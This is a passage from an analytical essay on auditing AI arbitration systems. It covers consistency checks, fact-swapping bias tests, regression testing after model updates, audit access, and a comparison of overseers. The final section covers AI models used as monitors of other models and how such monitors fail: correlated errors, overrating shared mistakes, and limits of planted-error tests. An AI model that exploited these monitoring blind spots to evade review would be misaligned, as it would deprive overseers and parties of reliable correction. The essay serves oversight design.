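An outside body could also give the system the same file many times. If the Buffalo subcontractor wins in 12 runs and loses in eight, the actual award depended partly on chance.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, ran this test on 500 disputes adapted from US appeal cases in which the judges had split two to one. They asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per case, using the settings that should have made the answers most consistent. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them; the answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument.

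These models are old, and the cases were unusually hard. But the expert's finding probably still matters for audits, because someone who read only one of the two answers would have had no reason to object, and the losing party in a real arbitration also sees only one answer.

Newer models can be very consistent and still wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked ten models whether contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention particular statements. For 30 of these questions, they collected 12 answers from each model, varying how they presented the request. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 questions, but six of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 25 questions, and only one of those answers was wrong.

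A majority vote among repeated answers helped little, because the system often repeated its mistake. Repeated runs would not find the misread notice clause either, because the system would misread it in all 20 runs and pass the test.

### Changing facts that should not matter

An auditor can also change one legally irrelevant fact and see whether the result changes. For the Buffalo file, it could swap the companies' names and sizes, so that a large contractor is claiming $40,000 from a three-person firm on the same contract and evidence. The award should still be $34,000. Swapping the legal roles gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the claimant normally has to prove its case, so a different award might be correct.

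An experiment shows why reading the reasons is not enough. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal against a war-crimes conviction that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

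Like the students, GPT-4o mostly followed the earlier ruling and ignored sympathy. When the ruling supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. Sympathy influenced the judges, but they never mentioned it in their reasons, so anyone checking their written decisions would have missed it. The influence appeared only when the researchers compared the versions.

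*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring, lending and law, by swapping details in the cases. Changing names or other signs of identity reversed 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing the prestige of a source reversed 5.8%, and rewording the same facts reversed 5%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers focus too much on demographic bias.

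Their averages are less striking given that changing only punctuation or a single synonym also reversed about 5% of decisions. An auditor has to measure this background variation before treating a reversal as bias. In finance, however, changing the source's prestige reversed 22.6% of decisions, far above the background rate. An AI arbitrator in a construction dispute might similarly give too much weight to an inspection report from a famous engineering firm, although an expert's qualifications are sometimes a legitimate reason to believe them.

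The auditor should submit each version separately, as *LLMs on Trial* (2025) did, so that the model cannot compare them. That study also distinguishes bias from uneven accuracy. If a system gives contractors $3,000 too much and subcontractors $3,000 too little, it is equally inaccurate for both groups but biased against subcontractors. A provider that published only its average error would hide the bias.

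### Retesting after every update

Newer models are not always better. *Silicon Formalism*, a second experiment by Posner and Saran, used a dispute over a car accident. The victim could recover $750,000 under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law. The correct choice of law depended on where the accident happened, where the two parties lived, and whether the court sat in Wyoming, which applies a fixed rule, or South Dakota, which applies a flexible standard. Sixty-one federal judges had each decided one version of the case, and GPT-5 decided each of eight versions 25 times.

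GPT-5 followed the law in all of its decisions and the older GPT-4o in 90%, but GPT-4.1, which came out between the two, did so in only 50%. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's rule, so it does not appear to have been guessing. An auditor who sampled only South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score, so test cases need to cover the different kinds of dispute that a provider handles.

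Settings can also affect decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the earlier ruling at one randomness setting and tended to do the opposite at another. Testing the underlying model alone could miss such a difference, so an auditor should test the complete system that customers use, including its prompts and settings.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual results, and those changes could decide who wins a case. Zhang's team found that GPT-5.6 Terra answered 75 of 90 requests correctly whether it had to give one answer at a time or 17, but seven of its answers differed. Three improved, three got worse, and one wrong answer replaced another.

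One way to test an update with little work is to run 300 old case files through both versions and have people examine only the cases whose results change. In the experiment with Lemon's customer complaints, a new version changed 11 of 99 decisions, which suggests that the number of cases to examine could be manageable. But this comparison cannot reveal a fault that both versions share, so some cases still need to be decided again blind.

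*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar system for American government agencies. Each agency would keep a dossier on its AI systems, recording their purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An important enough update would require a new public procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. Caputo notes that one evaluation can serve many decisions, so the cost of evaluation grows more slowly than the caseload. A private arbitration provider has no such duties under administrative law, so a statute, certificate or contract would have to impose them.

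### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of these tests except the consistency check require some idea of what the correct award would be. This is easy to work out when the system has added up an invoice wrongly, but much harder when the dispute depends on what a reasonable contractor would have understood from an email.

Even the car-accident experiment has this difficulty. The judges chose the law with the lower damages limit in 31% of cases, although it was the correct choice in 46% under the experiment's definition. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought the limit unjust, and that South Dakota's flexible standard may have let them avoid it. If so, the scores overstate the gap between the judges and GPT-5. According to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner still thought in April 2026 that AI was unlikely to replace human judges soon.

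Some of the judges' decisions were simply mistaken, however. Of the 17 judges who wrongly chose Nebraska law in South Dakota, nine looked at where the parties lived at the time of the trial rather than at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. So human errors can also share a cause, and a panel of arbitrators with similar training might overlook a fault because its members share a misconception.

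One solution is to check whether an AI system's awards fall within the range that human arbitrators would give. *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI on German law, judges AI graders in a similar way, against the range of human answers. If three arbitrators would award the Buffalo subcontractor $34,000, $37,000 and $40,000, an AI award of $34,000 would be within the range, but $20,000 would be too low.

That test alone would miss the overlooked email, because a system could still arrive at $34,000 without considering it. An auditor should therefore record definite mistakes, such as a missing document or a misquoted clause, separately from disagreements about the result. Reviewers who disagree about the right sum can usually still agree on whether the award addressed the email.

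A large sample can also reveal a slant that no single award would show. Suppose every AI award falls within the range of human awards, but in 100 out of 150 cases the subcontractor gets less than the median human award. A system with no slant would almost never produce such a lopsided result by chance. No subcontractor could prove the slant from its own award, and a court would have no reason to annul any of the awards.

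### Confidential files and closed cases

Confidentiality makes outside audits harder, but it mainly exists to protect the parties' business secrets, and publishing an error rate reveals none of them. The provider's rules could tell parties from the start that auditors may read their files under a duty of secrecy. The auditor could work on the provider's computers and publish only totals and descriptions of faults.

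An auditor should draw case numbers at random from a complete register, because a provider that chose the files could leave out the difficult ones. The auditor should also record any file that the provider withholds. Removing names protects the parties, but it could also remove the detail that triggered a bias. The provider also has to keep each version of the system available for testing.

Some providers will resist outside audits. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes over AI systems, in which the organisations responsible often denied harm, avoided scrutiny or made concessions to gain time. Regulators sometimes could not enforce their decisions abroad. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company with no offices or assets in the EU, did not comply with European privacy fines. The study selected well-documented disputes, which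 may not be typical. It would still be safer to make access for auditors a condition of certification than to ask for it after something goes wrong.

Even a successful audit may come too late to help the people it identifies. In the illustration, the auditor might find all 100 wrong awards after most of the deadlines have passed, and a regulator may have no power to reopen them. It could order the provider to fix the system and notify the losers, but that would not get the roofing company the $60,000 it should have won.

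The parties could agree in advance that their case will be decided again if an auditor confirms, within a year of the award, that a fault affected it. Every winner would then have to wait a year to be sure of keeping the money. Reopening cases only for confirmed faults in a particular version of the system would reduce that uncertainty, since most winners would never be affected. It would also give the provider a reason to dispute the auditor's findings.

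### Four kinds of overseer

Several kinds of outside body could look for the fault. An auditor examines a sample of cases, whether or not anyone has complained. An appeal panel of human arbitrators re-decides the cases that losers bring to it. An ombudsman investigates complaints, usually for free, and recommends a remedy. Another AI system could read every award. The table is based on the assumption that 5% of losers would appeal, the same share as go to court, and that 10% would complain to an ombudsman because complaining is free.

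| Overseer | How many of the 100 wrong awards it would see | What it could do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Courts, as now | Five, probably before five different judges | Usually uphold them |
| Auditor | About three in a sample of 150, then most of the others by searching for the clause | Have the provider fix the system, but not change any award |
| Human appeal panel | Five | Correct those five |
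| Ombudsman | Ten, all in one office | Recommend remedies and report a pattern |
| AI overseer | Between none and all 100 | Flag awards for people to check |

Only the appeal panel would return money to a losing party without further steps. But it would leave 95 wrong awards in place, and if different arbitrators heard the five appeals, they might miss the common cause, as the judges would. The institution could compare their decisions, but it might lose business if it published the pattern.

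An ombudsman is better placed to connect cases. Pi's team found that affected people usually act over their own losses, while public-interest groups can bring related cases together. Such groups would struggle to find each other's cases in confidential arbitration, but an ombudsman would receive all the complaints. Staff would notice ten complaints about the same clause among 500 only if they recorded what each complaint was about. Complaints would not expose a slant that each subcontractor experiences as a slightly disappointing award.

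The auditor is the most likely to find the fault, and is the only human overseer that does not depend on losing parties knowing that something went wrong. It works best alongside an appeal panel that can reopen the cases it identifies.

### AI systems as overseers

An AI overseer could read all 5,000 awards for much less than a panel of arbitrators would charge to read 150. But it might misread the notice clause in the same way as the system it is checking and approve all 100 wrong awards.

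In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies. Using a competitor's model to check an AI arbitrator would therefore help less than one might hope, particularly if both models are accurate.

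Multiple-choice questions are much simpler than awards, so the 60% figure does not predict how many faulty awards an overseer would miss. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on what their agreement is compared with, because even unrelated models may fail on the same hard questions. The reason for a shared failure makes little difference to the roofing company, which still loses the case if a confusing clause misleads both systems.

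Kim's team also had models grade each other. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models, so a weak overseer might flag a strong system's correct awards as errors. In the Polish exam described in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, none of the three AI candidates passed the written part, and the AI grader's assessments often differed from the official committee's. Those were 2025 models, and today's would probably do better.

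An AI overseer that agrees well with people on average may still misjudge individual awards. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated strongly with human ones. But the model rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, and its scores did not reflect how much people disagreed. An overseer with that tendency might condemn an unusual but defensible award.

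A provider or regulator can measure some of these weaknesses by inserting known mistakes into old awards and counting how many the overseer finds. Kim's team similarly recommends checking each combination of grader and model against correct answers. But planted mistakes show only how the overseer handles faults that someone has already thought of.

False alarms limit the savings. If the overseer wrongly flags 5% of the 4,900 sound awards, people have to check 245 of them, which is more than the auditor's whole sample. That may be worthwhile if the overseer also finds most of the 100 wrong awards, because the losing parties in those cases could then learn of the mistake before the deadline.

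People should also check some of the awards that the overseer approves. If the overseer has missed all 100 faulty awards, a random sample of 150 approved awards has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.
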